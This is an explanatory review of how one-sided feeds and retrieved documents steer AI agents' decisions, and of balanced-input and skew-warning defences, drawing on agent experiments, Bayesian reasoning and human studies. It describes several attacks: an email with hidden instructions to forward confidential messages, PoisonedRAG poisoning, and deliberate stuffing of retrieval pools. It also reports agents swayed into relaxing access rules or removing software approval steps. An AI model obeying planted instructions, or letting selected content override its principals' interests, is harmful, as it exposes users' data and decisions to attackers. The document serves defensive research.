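# Balanced input and skew warnings as defences against one-sided context in AI agents

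## How one-sided input reaches an agent, and the two defences

An AI agent is a language model that reads material, may use tools such as a web browser, and then makes or recommends a decision. Most of what it reads comes through another system, called a selector. For example, a search engine ranks pages, and a social feed ranks posts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches documents and passes them to the model with the question. The model's context is all the text it has when it answers. A selector can fill the context with items that mostly favour one position, even when every item is accurate, and the agent's decision may then move towards that position.

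Developers who want to limit this effect without retraining the model have two inexpensive options. They can give the model balanced input by choosing material that includes opposing positions, or they can add a skew warning, a note to the model that its material may overrepresent one side. Both are input-layer defences because they change what the model reads without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training).

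### From feed to decision

*Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (Usman, 2026) describes an experiment with an agent that advises a chief executive on where staff should work. The agent first scrolls through a social feed for ten turns. In each turn it sees five short posts, marks each one as like, share or skip, and gives a one-sentence reason. Recent exchanges stay in the conversation, so the context contains both the posts and the agent's own reactions to them. The agent then gets a single question with three permitted answers: a full return to the office, a hybrid arrangement, or a remote-first policy.

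Usman held the model, its persona and the wording of the question fixed and varied only the posts. In one version, the selector drew posts at random from a pool spread evenly over five levels of opinion. In another, all five posts on every turn argued for the office. None of these posts contained an instruction to the agent, but some of the models changed their recommendation.

The agent cannot see what the selector left out. If it receives fifty pro-office posts, it cannot tell from its context alone whether everyone on the platform holds that opinion or a ranker dropped everything else.

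AI agents already read feeds outside the laboratory. Moltbook is a large social platform exclusively for AI agents, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared nine methods of predicting which of its forums an agent would engage with next. The agents' written persona descriptions added nothing to the predictions, and most of the predictive power came from signals from the platform and its forums. If a recommender used those signals, an agent's stated role would have little effect on what the agent was shown.

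Skew can arise unintentionally because retrievers rank documents by relevance. As Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, a set of highly relevant documents can still cover only one side of a dispute. Someone can also create skew deliberately by manipulating the ranking or adding accurate documents in bulk to the collection that the retriever searches. Yang and colleagues list web crawling, user uploads and automated data pipelines as possible routes for adding such documents.

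### Why a filter finds nothing to remove

Much of the security work on agents concerns prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as instructions placed in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. In an example from Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, a user asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email contains instructions in white text, invisible to the user, to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. Such attacks are possible because applications combine the developer's instructions and other people's text in one context, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) stresses that no mechanism reliably separates them.

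The usual defences target commands planted in the content an agent reads. Anthropic runs classifiers over all untrusted content that enters the context to flag adversarial commands in hidden text, manipulated images or deceptive interface elements. The mitigations listed by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, include filtering instructions out of third-party data and training models to rank trusted instructions above untrusted ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds checks for unexpected encodings and for data that breaks the source's expected format. A post arguing that teams work better in the same building contains no command for these defences to find. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, observe that the model may have no competing instruction to reject. The agent can carry out the task it was given, in the right format, and still favour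 a different answer because of what it read.

In a different kind of attack, the attacker plants false documents. In one test in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), five malicious texts per target question, hidden among about 2.7 million clean ones, produced the attacker's chosen answer for 97% of the questions. Defenders can at least check false claims. *Attacks by Content* (2025) proposes that agents retrieve outside evidence on the claims they meet, and suggests consulting databases of earlier fact-checks, because misleading claims often recur.

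Fact-checking does not catch one-sided documents whose claims are true. Yang and colleagues made 588 one-sided documents for their experiments and had two people assess 252 of them. After a review of the doubtful cases, all 252 were judged to make verifiable claims supported by the supplied sources and to take a clearly one-sided stance. Filters that group documents by meaning and discard the outliers may also miss such documents, since an accurate pro-office document covers the same subject as the others.

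A filter that checks items one at a time must treat the same post the same way in every feed. A pro-office post from the one-sided feed could also appear in a fair feed, where it would belong. If the filter keeps the post in the fair feed, it also keeps it in the one-sided feed, and a filter strict enough to delete it would remove the office side from the fair feed. The skew lies in the proportions, so only a check that counts across the whole set can detect it.

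Experiments do not always isolate the effect of selection as cleanly as this argument does. Usman's pro-office posts came from a language model told to argue persuasively, so a filter for persuasive style might have caught some of them. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) used arguments written by people for human readers, taken from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, and still found that models changed their stance on most of the contested issues tested. One-sided input is also becoming harder to distinguish from prompt injection. OpenAI reports that the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Recognising such an injection becomes as hard for a classifier as recognising a lie, and the classifier often lacks the context it needs.

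### Influence that an agent should accept

Making an agent ignore its feed would stop the feed from swaying it, but would also defeat the purpose of having one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says of retrieval in general that material which cannot influence the answer provides little value. If the feed includes a well-documented account of a firm that lost half its engineers after ordering them back to the office, an adviser should consider it. Zheng and colleagues likewise accept that a changed answer is not necessarily an error, since outside information can be a valid reason to change it.

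They object to influence without such a reason. In their example, a user wants the cheapest hotel that offers free cancellation and is within a ten-minute walk of a station. A review praising the lobby of a cheaper hotel without free cancellation is relevant to the subject but not to the decision, so it should not affect the agent's choice. The office question is harder because it has no such list of requirements. Almost any post about commuting or teamwork is somewhat relevant to it, and the influence is improper only to the extent that it comes from the agent treating fifty selected posts as a fair sample of opinion or experience.

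How much an agent should yield is also partly a matter of values. Triedman and Shmatikov decline to say whether models should be open to argument, because one user will welcome a shift that another, with different political or ethical views, considers a fault. A defence against one-sided input is therefore harder to get right than a defence against injection, because it should let a true post from a one-sided selection have some effect, while an injected command should have none.

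### What each defence changes

Balanced input changes the evidence the model receives. Yang and colleagues built a version that sits between the retriever and the model. The retriever returns 50 ranked documents, and a small classifier labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral on the question. The system then selects the top two supporting documents, the top two opposing documents and one neutral document. If the top 20 contain too few of any category, it searches down to rank 50. The labelling took about 89 milliseconds on one graphics processor, roughly 1.5% of the time the main model took to write its answer.

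The method can only rearrange what the retriever has found. When the 50 documents contain too few from some category, the system fills the remaining places by rank, and the "balanced" set may still lean to one side. Somebody also has to decide what the sides are, which is awkward for a question with three answers, and equal numbers do not guarantee equally strong arguments. Experiments also define "balanced" differently. Triedman and Shmatikov used equal numbers of arguments for each side. In Usman's June 2026 protocol, the balanced feed combined two pro-office posts with three random ones on each turn, which on average still tilts towards the office. Balancing the input also does not remove any lean the model acquired in training.

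A skew warning tells the model that its input may be one-sided, without changing the input. Usman placed a single sentence before the same all-office feed, disclosing that someone might have selected the posts adversarially. Yang and colleagues told the model that the documents might be imbalanced, but also asked it to weigh the strongest evidence on both sides equally and not to accept a conclusion because a document is longer or more forceful. These added instructions are a reminder, meaning a general instruction to be critical or objective that gives no information about how the input was chosen. A model given both a warning and a reminder might be responding to either, so the distinction matters when interpreting the results.

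A warning takes only a few words and requires no classifier, but acting on it is difficult. The model has to judge which way the material leans and by how much, then work out what the missing posts would have contained. Yang and colleagues note that a prompt cannot add material for the absent side. The model can supply the case for remote work itself if it knows that case from its training, but it cannot supply evidence from a missing set of internal company documents.

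### Three yardsticks for "more neutral"

Researchers who test these defences want to know whether they make decisions more neutral, and they measure this in at least three ways.

One way to judge a defence is whether it returns the agent to its unaided answer, the decision the model makes on the same question with no added material. This is convenient to measure, but the unaided answer is often far from neutral. Across 575 combinations of model and issue, Triedman and Shmatikov found 222 (38.6%) in which the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before reading any argument. Sometimes the model rarely gives an unaided answer at all. Claude Opus 4 refused 83.3% of the time on gun control, and supplying arguments of any kind sharply reduced its refusals. A defence can also change the unaided answer. When Zheng and colleagues added a reminder to think critically, the rate of less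 cautious choices fell from about 43% to 34% even with nothing extra to read. Part of the reminder's apparent protection came from that fall, an effect they call "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness".

The directional gap avoids the moving baseline by comparing two opposite one-sided inputs with each other. It is the difference between the model's average decision after a pro-remote feed and its average decision after a pro-office feed. A smaller gap means the selector has less power over the outcome, but an agent that ignores all evidence also scores zero.

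Yang and colleagues calculate a stance score by coding each answer as +1 if it supports the proposition, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it opposes it, then averaging the codes over a set of contested questions. They leave out refusals because counting them as 0 would make a model that declines to answer look more neutral. A score near zero shows only that the answers balance on average. A model that firmly supported the proposition on 105 questions and firmly opposed it on another 105 would score exactly zero without giving a single even-handed answer.

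An invented example shows how far the measures can differ. The office decision scores 0 for a full return, 1 for hybrid and 2 for remote-first, and the scores are averaged over many runs. Subtracting 1 from the average puts it on the stance score's −1 to +1 scale, though it covers one question asked repeatedly instead of many questions.

| What the agent read (invented figures) | Average decision, 0 to 2 | Distance from unaided answer | Score after subtracting 1 |
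|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Pro-office feed | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pro-remote feed | 1.9 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| Balanced set | 1.3 | 0.5 | +0.3 |

The directional gap between the two feeds is 0.9. Replacing both feeds with the same balanced set removes the gap, so the defence succeeds completely by that measure. Measured by distance from the unaided answer, the result depends on which feed the agent would otherwise have read. The balanced set leaves the agent 0.5 points from the unaided answer, compared with 0.8 for the pro-office feed and 0.1 for the pro-remote feed. On the stance score, the balanced set improves on the unaided answer, but the wholly one-sided pro-office feed has the best result in the table because it happened to push a remote-leaning model to the midpoint.

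These figures don't show which policy the company should adopt. If remote-first is the better choice, the pro-remote feed produced the best advice of the four, and the balanced set produced worse advice than no reading at all. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a model's sensitivity to its input separately from the quality of its decisions. Measuring decision quality requires a task with a known right answer.

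## How a reader should weigh selected evidence, and how people do

Probability theory gives a right answer for a simplified case in which the reader can only count reports. The reader starts with a 50% belief, called the prior, that a claim is true. The reports are independent, and each is favourable with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each favourable report and divides them by 1.5 for each unfavourable one. Five favourable reports drawn at random raise the odds from 1:1 to about 7.6:1, which is a belief of 88%.

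### Allowing for a selector

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a selector passes on only favourable reports, whether or not the claim is true. The probability of seeing five favourable reports is then 0.9 × 0.6⁵ + 0.1, or about 0.170, if the claim is true, and 0.9 × 0.4⁵ + 0.1, or about 0.109, if it is false. The five reports are only 1.56 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the reader's belief in the claim should be 61%. If the chance of a selector is 50%, it should be 52%.

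| Favourable reports seen, with none unfavourable | Belief if the draw is random | Belief with a 10% chance of a selector | Belief with a 50% chance of a selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 53% |
| 3 | 77% | 65% | 53% |
| 5 | 88% | 61% | 52% |
| 10 | 98% | 51% | 50% |

If a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a selector chose the reports, their belief in the claim should peak at 65% after three favourable reports and then fall, even if every further report is favourable. A long unanimous run is unlikely in a random draw, so it is evidence of a selector. After five favourable reports, the reader should think a selector is 72% likely. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse the same effect in legal evidence, archaeology and the testing of prime numbers for cryptography. They find that even a small chance of a systemic failure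 makes high confidence very hard to reach.

A reader who is certain that the evidence was selected to favour one side should not change their view at all. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) states the general principle that one-sided evidence is uninformative if it would have arrived whatever the truth, so a Bayesian keeps the prior. In this special case, returning an agent to its unaided answer is also correct. By the same arithmetic, the fifty pro-office posts in Usman's feed should barely change an adviser's answer if the adviser began with a 10% suspicion of the feed and treats each post as one such report.

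A skew warning changes which column of the table applies, because it adds information about how the reports arrived but not about the claim itself. If the warning is mistaken and the five reports were a random draw, a reader who accepts a 50% chance of a selector lowers their estimate from 88%, the right answer, to 52%.

### What a fixed quota loses

Balanced input includes reports from the side that a selector may have left out, but a fixed quota hides how common each kind of report was. Suppose the full pool holds 60 favourable reports and 40 unfavourable ones. The surplus of 20 favours the claim by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, so someone who reads the whole pool should be almost certain that the claim is true. Someone who reads only two reports of each kind should stay at 50%, because the reports cancel exactly. They would see the same mix if the pool held 40 favourable reports and 60 unfavourable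 ones.

How much information a quota hides depends on how well the pool's proportions reflect the evidence. The figure of 3,300 to 1 assumes a hundred independent reports, and a hundred articles that repeat ten original findings are much weaker evidence. If somebody has stuffed the pool with favourable documents, the 60 to 40 split is a poor guide to whether the claim is true, so hiding it loses little. A developer could print the pool's totals beside the balanced set. That would restore the lost information if the pool is honest, but would expose the reader to the manipulation again if it has been stuffed.

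Documents also contain reasons, which a reader misses by only counting the documents on each side. A reader with two documents on each side may notice that one side offers a controlled trial and the other an anecdote, and can then reasonably move from the midpoint towards the side with the trial. The reader can also check an argument's logic regardless of who selected it. When documents have substantial content, a quota therefore loses less information than counting alone would imply, and a one-sided set can justify some change in belief even when the reader knows it is one-sided.

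Weak evidence can even count against the side that offers it. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) models a world in which only successful experiments get reported, and shows that an additional weak success can lower a rational observer's belief in a claim. Weak successes suggest that many people have been looking for evidence, and if the claim were true, one of them would probably have found something stronger. Brown University (2011) describes experiments by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman in which weak supporting evidence could also make people think a prediction less likely than if they had received no evidence. The 2022 model shows that this "weak evidence effect", which psychologists had explained as a mistake, need not be one when the reader suspects selective reporting.

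### Sceptical readers and opposed advocates

The worked example treats the selector as a fixed filter. A reader who knows which outcome the selector wants can also ask what it would have shown if it had better evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when this reasoning is enough. In their setting the parties provide verifiable information, so the danger is in what they leave out.

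A decision maker may be able to learn the truth from one interested party if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed, both about the relevant facts and about what the party wants. This is called unravelling, which *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces to papers by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981. In an invented example, an advocate of office work has run a trial whose effect on output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10%, and can publish the true figure or stay silent. If readers took silence to mean the average, 5%, every advocate with a better figure would publish. Only advocates below 5% would then stay silent, and their average figure would be 2.5%. Once readers took silence to mean 2.5%, advocates above that would publish too, and this would continue until silence meant zero and readers could learn every figure without hearing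 from an opponent.

Unravelling stops early when silence has an innocent explanation. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* cites a 1985 model by Dye in which the sender may have no evidence, and a sender with evidence can pretend to have none. If half the advocates in the invented case never ran a trial, unravelling stops at about 4.1%. Advocates with lower figures stay silent, and the reader cannot tell them from advocates with nothing to publish, so the reader estimates about 4.1% for anyone silent. An agent reading a feed usually does not know who chose the posts or why, so it lacks the knowledge that a lone sceptic needs, according to Milgrom and Roberts.

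Adding a competing source does not generally protect a decision maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and strategic skill when the parties providing information have sufficiently opposed interests, or when the decision maker is trying to advance those parties' welfare. In other settings, the decision maker needs both competing sources and scepticism.

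*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) uses a simple model to show why opposition helps. The reader must choose between two actions, and each action has an advocate who can prove the true state of affairs at no cost. Whichever action is right for the reader, its advocate also wants it and can prove the case, so the reader always chooses correctly. With only the first advocate present, the reader can make mistakes when that advocate wants the first action but the second would serve the reader better.

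Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing evidence is costly, a reader can be worse off with more senders, because each may disclose less when it expects the others to disclose more.

Balanced input presents both sides of a question, as opposed advocates do, but without the advocates' incentives. A retriever picks texts because they rank highly for the question, and no advocate has chosen them as the best available reply to the other side. The theory's support for opposed advocates therefore applies only partly to a balanced set of retrieved documents.

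### People who know that they have seen one side

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and Tversky tested whether people correct for one-sided evidence, as they should in theory. They gave 137 students short accounts of six legal cases. In one, a drug store had a union representative arrested for refusing to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. Some participants read only the background to a case, some also read one side's arguments, and a group called jurors read both sides and voted. Everyone then estimated how many of 20 jurors had found for the plaintiff.

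The experimenters deliberately made the missing side easy to reconstruct. The arguments added no facts to the background, and most were predictable from it. The instructions also stated repeatedly, in writing and aloud, that the jurors had read both sides. Everyone who read only one side therefore received an accurate and prominent skew warning.

This was not enough to prevent bias. Participants who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Jurors, who had the full case, predicted 11.3. One-sided readers also gave narrower ranges around their estimates, which suggests they were more confident. But those who read only the defendant's side were no more accurate than the jurors, and those who read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate. The bias was largest when both sides had strong,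 equally persuasive arguments, which is also when a one-sided feed can most influence the outcome.

A longer, spoken presentation had a larger effect. In another experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver closing arguments of nearly four minutes a side, and the two one-sided groups differed by almost five votes out of 20.

Brenner and colleagues then gave 149 students one side of each of two civil cases, and asked half of them to rate the strength of the other side's arguments before making their predictions. The gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students rated the missing side as only slightly weaker than the side they had read. They seem to have had a reasonable opinion of the missing case all along, but not to have used it in their predictions until asked about it.

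Unlike the legal cases, the task in Enke (2020), *What You See Is All There Is*, has a single correct estimate that a reader of one-sided evidence could calculate. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants at a University of Bonn laboratory earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. An information source then revealed the remaining numbers on the side of that guess, adding others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it before starting.

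In one round, a participant who had guessed "above 100" saw 110, 150, 110 and 150. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70, and the best estimate was (520 + 140)/6, or 110. Anyone who averaged only the visible numbers would answer 130. The 74 participants in this condition answered 119.4 on average. A control group of 38 received the same information, except that they saw a 70 or a 130 on the screen in place of each hidden number. They answered 109.8 on average.

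Few individuals consistently made a half-correction, although the answer of 119.4 looks like one. Enke scored each answer from 0, for the correct calculation, to 1, for ignoring the hidden numbers entirely. Across three versions of the task, about half the participants answered consistently enough to classify, and 87% of these either calculated correctly or ignored the hidden numbers. A treatment that halves the average bias in a group may therefore remove the bias in some readers and leave others as biased as before.

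Further treatments suggest why people go wrong. Nearly 80% could give the correct average for numbers known to lie above or below 100, so most could do the necessary calculation. Feedback on earlier rounds did not help. Participants ignored hidden numbers to about the same degree even when the source hid them at random, which removed the selection problem. Neglect increased when the visible numbers were harder to average, although the hidden ones were just as easy to infer. Enke concludes that many people never thought of the hidden numbers. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

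Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect in an investment game too, where people learned from other players' outcomes. The hint in Enke's task and the rating question in the legal cases both directed participants' attention to the missing material. Participants already knew the material was incomplete, so the improvement came from thinking about what was missing. A skew warning that prompts the reader to assess the other side may therefore work better than one that only discloses the skew.

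### Correcting for a known slant

Even readers who keep a source's bias in mind tend to correct for it too little. In *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs* (Moran, Vidal-Perez and Dolan, 2025), 200 people managed a virtual art gallery. On each turn they chose a painting, and an agency estimated what a copy would sell for. Some agencies overestimated by $3 on average, some underestimated by $3, and some were neutral. In the first phase, participants also saw the true prices, so they could learn each agency's bias. In the second, they saw only the estimates and had to subtract the bias themselves.

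According to a learning model fitted to their choices, participants took $1.90 off the inflated estimates and added $0.95 to the deflated ones, when the right correction was $3 in both cases. These conditions favoured correction, since the bias was constant and participants had watched it operate. A skew warning seldom gives a reader the size of the bias or a chance to learn it.

The biased agencies also affected how people judged the neutral ones. Once the true prices were no longer shown, participants tended to classify a neutral agency as biased in the opposite direction to the biased agency it appeared with. A neutral document in a set that leans one way might be misread in the same way.

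The closest comparison of warnings with balanced input in people comes from research on search engines. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. In one, biased rankings of election-related results shifted voting preferences by 39.0%. *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2016) reports that alerts about the bias reduced the effect, and that people who saw them spent more time on lower-ranked results. The only method Epstein and Robertson found that removed the effect completely was to alternate results favouring each candidate.

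An alert works better here than it could for an agent that receives a fixed set of documents, because a warned reader could still open the opposing pages further down the list.

### Warnings about persuasive AI

Two studies from 2026 tested warnings on people who were about to talk with a language model that would try to change their minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, one on housing policy and the other on fifteen political questions, such as the minimum wage and the death penalty. The models generally argued against the participant's starting position. The general warning was that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In the second experiment, some participants also received a specific warning naming the answer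 the model had been told to promote.

Without a warning, participants moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the model argued. The warnings reduced that movement by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). They had only a small effect on overall trust in generative AI, which was not statistically significant.

Naming the direction of the skew made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, although both estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. An ideal reader who only counted arguments would have treated the two warnings very differently, because the general one raises the possibility of selection and the specific one confirms it. The participants may have been reacting to the idea of a persuader more than calculating how far to discount the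 arguments. The results also do not show whether a 48% reduction was too much or too little, because the questions have no agreed answers to check it against.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that conflicts with what academic economists largely agree on, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation, with instructions to remain truthful. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the opposing political party. A stronger version of this warning added facts and a photograph linking the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to that party.

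Among people who read nothing beforehand, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter cue (23% less) and 0.86 after the stronger one (28% less). The share of people who fully reversed their view was 34.4% without a cue and 22.1% with the stronger one. The content supported the expert consensus, so the distrust that might protect a reader from slanted persuasion left more people with a mistaken belief.

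A milder notice, which mentioned possible bias without giving a direction and added that AI companies try to correct it, had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's general warning also gave no direction, yet it worked. The wording may explain the difference, because their warning described a motive (to persuade) and a method (emphasising one side), while the milder notice described an unintended flaw. This explanation is a guess, since the studies also differed in their topics and measures.

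The transcripts suggest that the partisan cues worked by prompting participants to argue with the model. DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that participants disengaged or simply dismissed it, and those who saw the stronger cue wrote more and argued back more. The rating question in the legal experiments encouraged roughly the same response, supplying the other side's case, and brought predictions closer together. In the economics conversations, however, the case participants supplied was usually the misconception they had started with.

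## Experiments with simulated feeds and document sets

Usman tested both defences on language models in two versions of one study. In the June 2026 version, which used the agent that advises a chief executive on office policy, balanced input and a skew warning each seemed to protect a small model from a one-sided feed. The October 2026 version used a fairer comparison, more models and a different measure. The warning made almost no difference on average in that version, and Usman withdrew one of the June conclusions.

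### The June results

Each model ran 20 times on each feed. Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download and run, recommended a remote-first policy in all 20 runs after an ordinary feed drawn at random. After a feed of only pro-office posts, it recommended remote-first in 10 runs, hybrid in nine and a full return to the office in one. Google's Gemma 4-e4b recommended remote-first eight times after the ordinary feed and never after the pro-office feed. Two Qwen models from Alibaba chose hybrid in at least 18 of 20 runs after either feed.

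Anthropic's model Claude wrote the posts for these runs. To check that the effect did not depend on Claude's writing style, Usman repeated the Llama runs with new posts by Gemma 4. The pro-office feed then had an even stronger effect.

| What Llama 3.2-3B read | Remote-first answers, posts by Claude | Remote-first answers, posts by Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 100% | 100% |
| Only pro-office posts | 50% | 5% |
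| "Balanced" feed | 95% | 65% |
| Only pro-office posts, with a warning | 85% | 45% |

Usman notes that the defences restored more percentage points where the feed had done more damage. They also restored a smaller share of the loss in those cases. With Claude's posts, the balanced feed recovered 45 of the 50 lost points and the warning recovered 35. With Gemma's posts, the balanced feed recovered 60 of the 95 lost points and the warning recovered 40, which is less than half.

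Twenty runs per condition are too few to say which defence was better. The balanced feed produced 19 remote-first answers to the warning's 17 with one set of posts and 13 to 9 with the other, and chance could easily produce either difference. The evidence that the warning had any effect is also uneven. After a correction for making four such comparisons, its improvement over the unwarned feed would remain significant with Gemma's posts (uncorrected p = 0.008) but not with Claude's (uncorrected p = 0.041).

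Neither defence helped Gemma 4 as a decision maker. It recommended remote-first in eight of 20 runs after ordinary posts, but chose hybrid in every run after either the balanced feed or the warning. Usman suggests that the model favoured hybrid so strongly that the defences could do little.

### What the "balanced" feed contained

The balanced feed still leaned towards the office, because each turn contained two pro-office posts and three ordinary ones. If two of the five opinion levels in the ordinary pool favoured the office and two opposed it, an average turn contained 3.2 posts for the office, 1.2 against it and 0.6 neutral.

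Even this may overstate the remote side. Usman says the ordinary posts, which Claude wrote, were drawn uniformly from a pool of 500 on five topics, including nuclear energy and human gene editing. If taken literally, about four in five ordinary posts had nothing to do with office work. The "balanced" feed would then have been two pro-office posts a turn surrounded by unrelated material.

In another June test, Usman varied only the number of pro-office posts in each turn of the Llama runs. The results show how much of the recovery such dilution could explain.

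| Pro-office posts in each turn of five | Remote-first answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 65% |

A feed with two pro-office posts in five has the same mixture as the balanced feed, and the two results, 90% and 95%, differ by one run. Over ten turns, the agent read 20 pro-office posts instead of 50. It may have returned to its usual answer because it read fewer pro-office posts, whether or not it also read arguments for remote work. To separate these explanations, an experiment could fill the three remaining places with off-topic posts in one condition and pro-remote posts in another.

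The dose test also gives an idea of the noise in these figures. Its last row repeats the all-office feed, which produced 65% here and 50% in the main experiment.

The warned agent read the same fifty pro-office posts as the unwarned one, so dilution cannot explain the warning's effect. On Llama, the warning result is therefore the clearer evidence for a defence, although its effect is smaller.

### The claim about defaults

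In June, Usman also proposed that a one-sided feed could tip a decision the model was uncertain about, but could not change an answer it already favoured or held firmly. Some of the evidence came from a pro-remote feed, which left Llama recommending remote-first in all 20 runs. Additional decisions also supported the rule. Llama never agreed to adopt a risky piece of outside software, whatever it read, and Gemma 4 never agreed to relax rules on access to computer systems.

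The June data contain strong evidence against this rule. Llama showed no uncertainty about remote work before the one-sided feeds. Its remote-first rate was already 100%, so the pro-remote feed could not have raised it, but the pro-office feed cut it in half. Gemma 4 backed universal basic income in none of its 20 runs after ordinary posts and in 95% of runs after a one-sided feed. Its support for removing an approval step before software goes live rose from 0% to 75%. These answers had looked firm until the feed moved them. Calling a default "firm" only when a feed has failed to shift it would make the rule true by definition.

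The October version withdraws the claim. This matters to anyone deciding where to spend effort on defences, because the rule would have let them ask the agent the question several times with no added material and, if it always gave the same answer, assume that a selector could not move it. Llama on remote work and Gemma 4 on basic income would both have passed that check.

### A matched comparison

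The June experiment compared pro-office posts, which Claude had written to persuade, with ordinary posts that were not written for that purpose. The two feeds therefore differed in both viewpoint and strength of argument.

Between the two versions, Usman and Williamson (2026) studied a similar problem on a simulated social platform in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*. Twelve agents posted and voted over six rounds, and the researchers fixed their analysis before looking at the results. They tested whether four slanted accounts persuade better than one. Four accounts normally also produce more posts, so the researchers held exposure constant. From the second round on, every agent saw one slanted post and four ordinary ones, whether the slanted posts came from one account or four.

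When exposure was matched, the four accounts had no reliable advantage. On an opinion scale from −3 to +3, the difference was +0.057 in four small models and −0.040 in larger versions of three of them, and both 95% intervals included zero. In a separate comparison, agents that read one another's posts, ranked by likes, used slightly more similar wording than agents that saw no posts. Usman and Williamson call this "not general opinion capture", since agents can share a vocabulary and still disagree.

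Usman brought the same discipline to the feed study in October. Both feeds now came from a matched pool, in which arguments for remote work mirrored arguments for the office. One office item calls the collaboration of a shared workplace irreplaceable. A remote item praises flexibility as a more sustainable rhythm of work. The selector could favour either side, and Usman compared the two resulting feeds directly. With the office, hybrid and remote options numbered 0, 1 and 2, the formula is:

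gap = average decision after the office-selected feed − average decision after the remote-selected feed

This is the directional gap with the subtraction reversed, so a negative number means the agent moved the way the selector wanted. The largest possible effect in that direction is −2, which occurs when the agent always chooses the office after one feed and remote work after the other.

Changing which posts the agent read produced a gap of −0.68, equivalent to a net move of one step, such as from remote-first to hybrid, in 34 of 50 decisions. Changing only the order of the posts produced a gap of −0.06, which was not distinguishable from zero.

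Order can matter more in other settings. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave six models biomedical questions with documents that contradicted each other. Reversing two conflicting documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers, and every model was more accurate when the correct document came first. Swapping two documents is a bigger change than rearranging dozens of short posts that make similar points. An average near zero could also result from individual answers moving in opposite directions. If an agent reads only the top of a ranked list, the order also determines which items enter its context.

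### A five-document test

If an agent's unaided answer does not reveal how easily a feed will sway it, a developer needs to test the agent with slanted material. Running long feeds for every decision is slow, so Usman tried a shorter test. The agent made its decision after five office-selected documents in some runs and five remote-selected documents in others. Usman used the gap between those decisions to predict the gap after 45 documents.

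Usman checked the forecast on three models held back for the purpose: LFM2.5 from Liquid AI, Granite 4 from IBM and the Swiss model Apertus. Each answered six questions about the same dispute, covering the general work policy, office spending, where to recruit, whether attendance should count in performance reviews, who should be exempt from office rules, and how to organise teams. Across the 18 combinations of model and question, the rank correlation between the short and full tests was 0.855, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the combinations identically.

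The short test was less dependable as a warning. Thirteen of the 18 combinations had a full gap of at least 0.20 in either direction, but the short test came out below 0.20 in four of those.

| Missed combination | Gap after five documents | Gap after 45 documents |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, exemptions | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Apertus, recruitment | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Apertus, performance reviews | +0.05 | +0.35 |
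| Apertus, team organisation | −0.05 | −0.35 |

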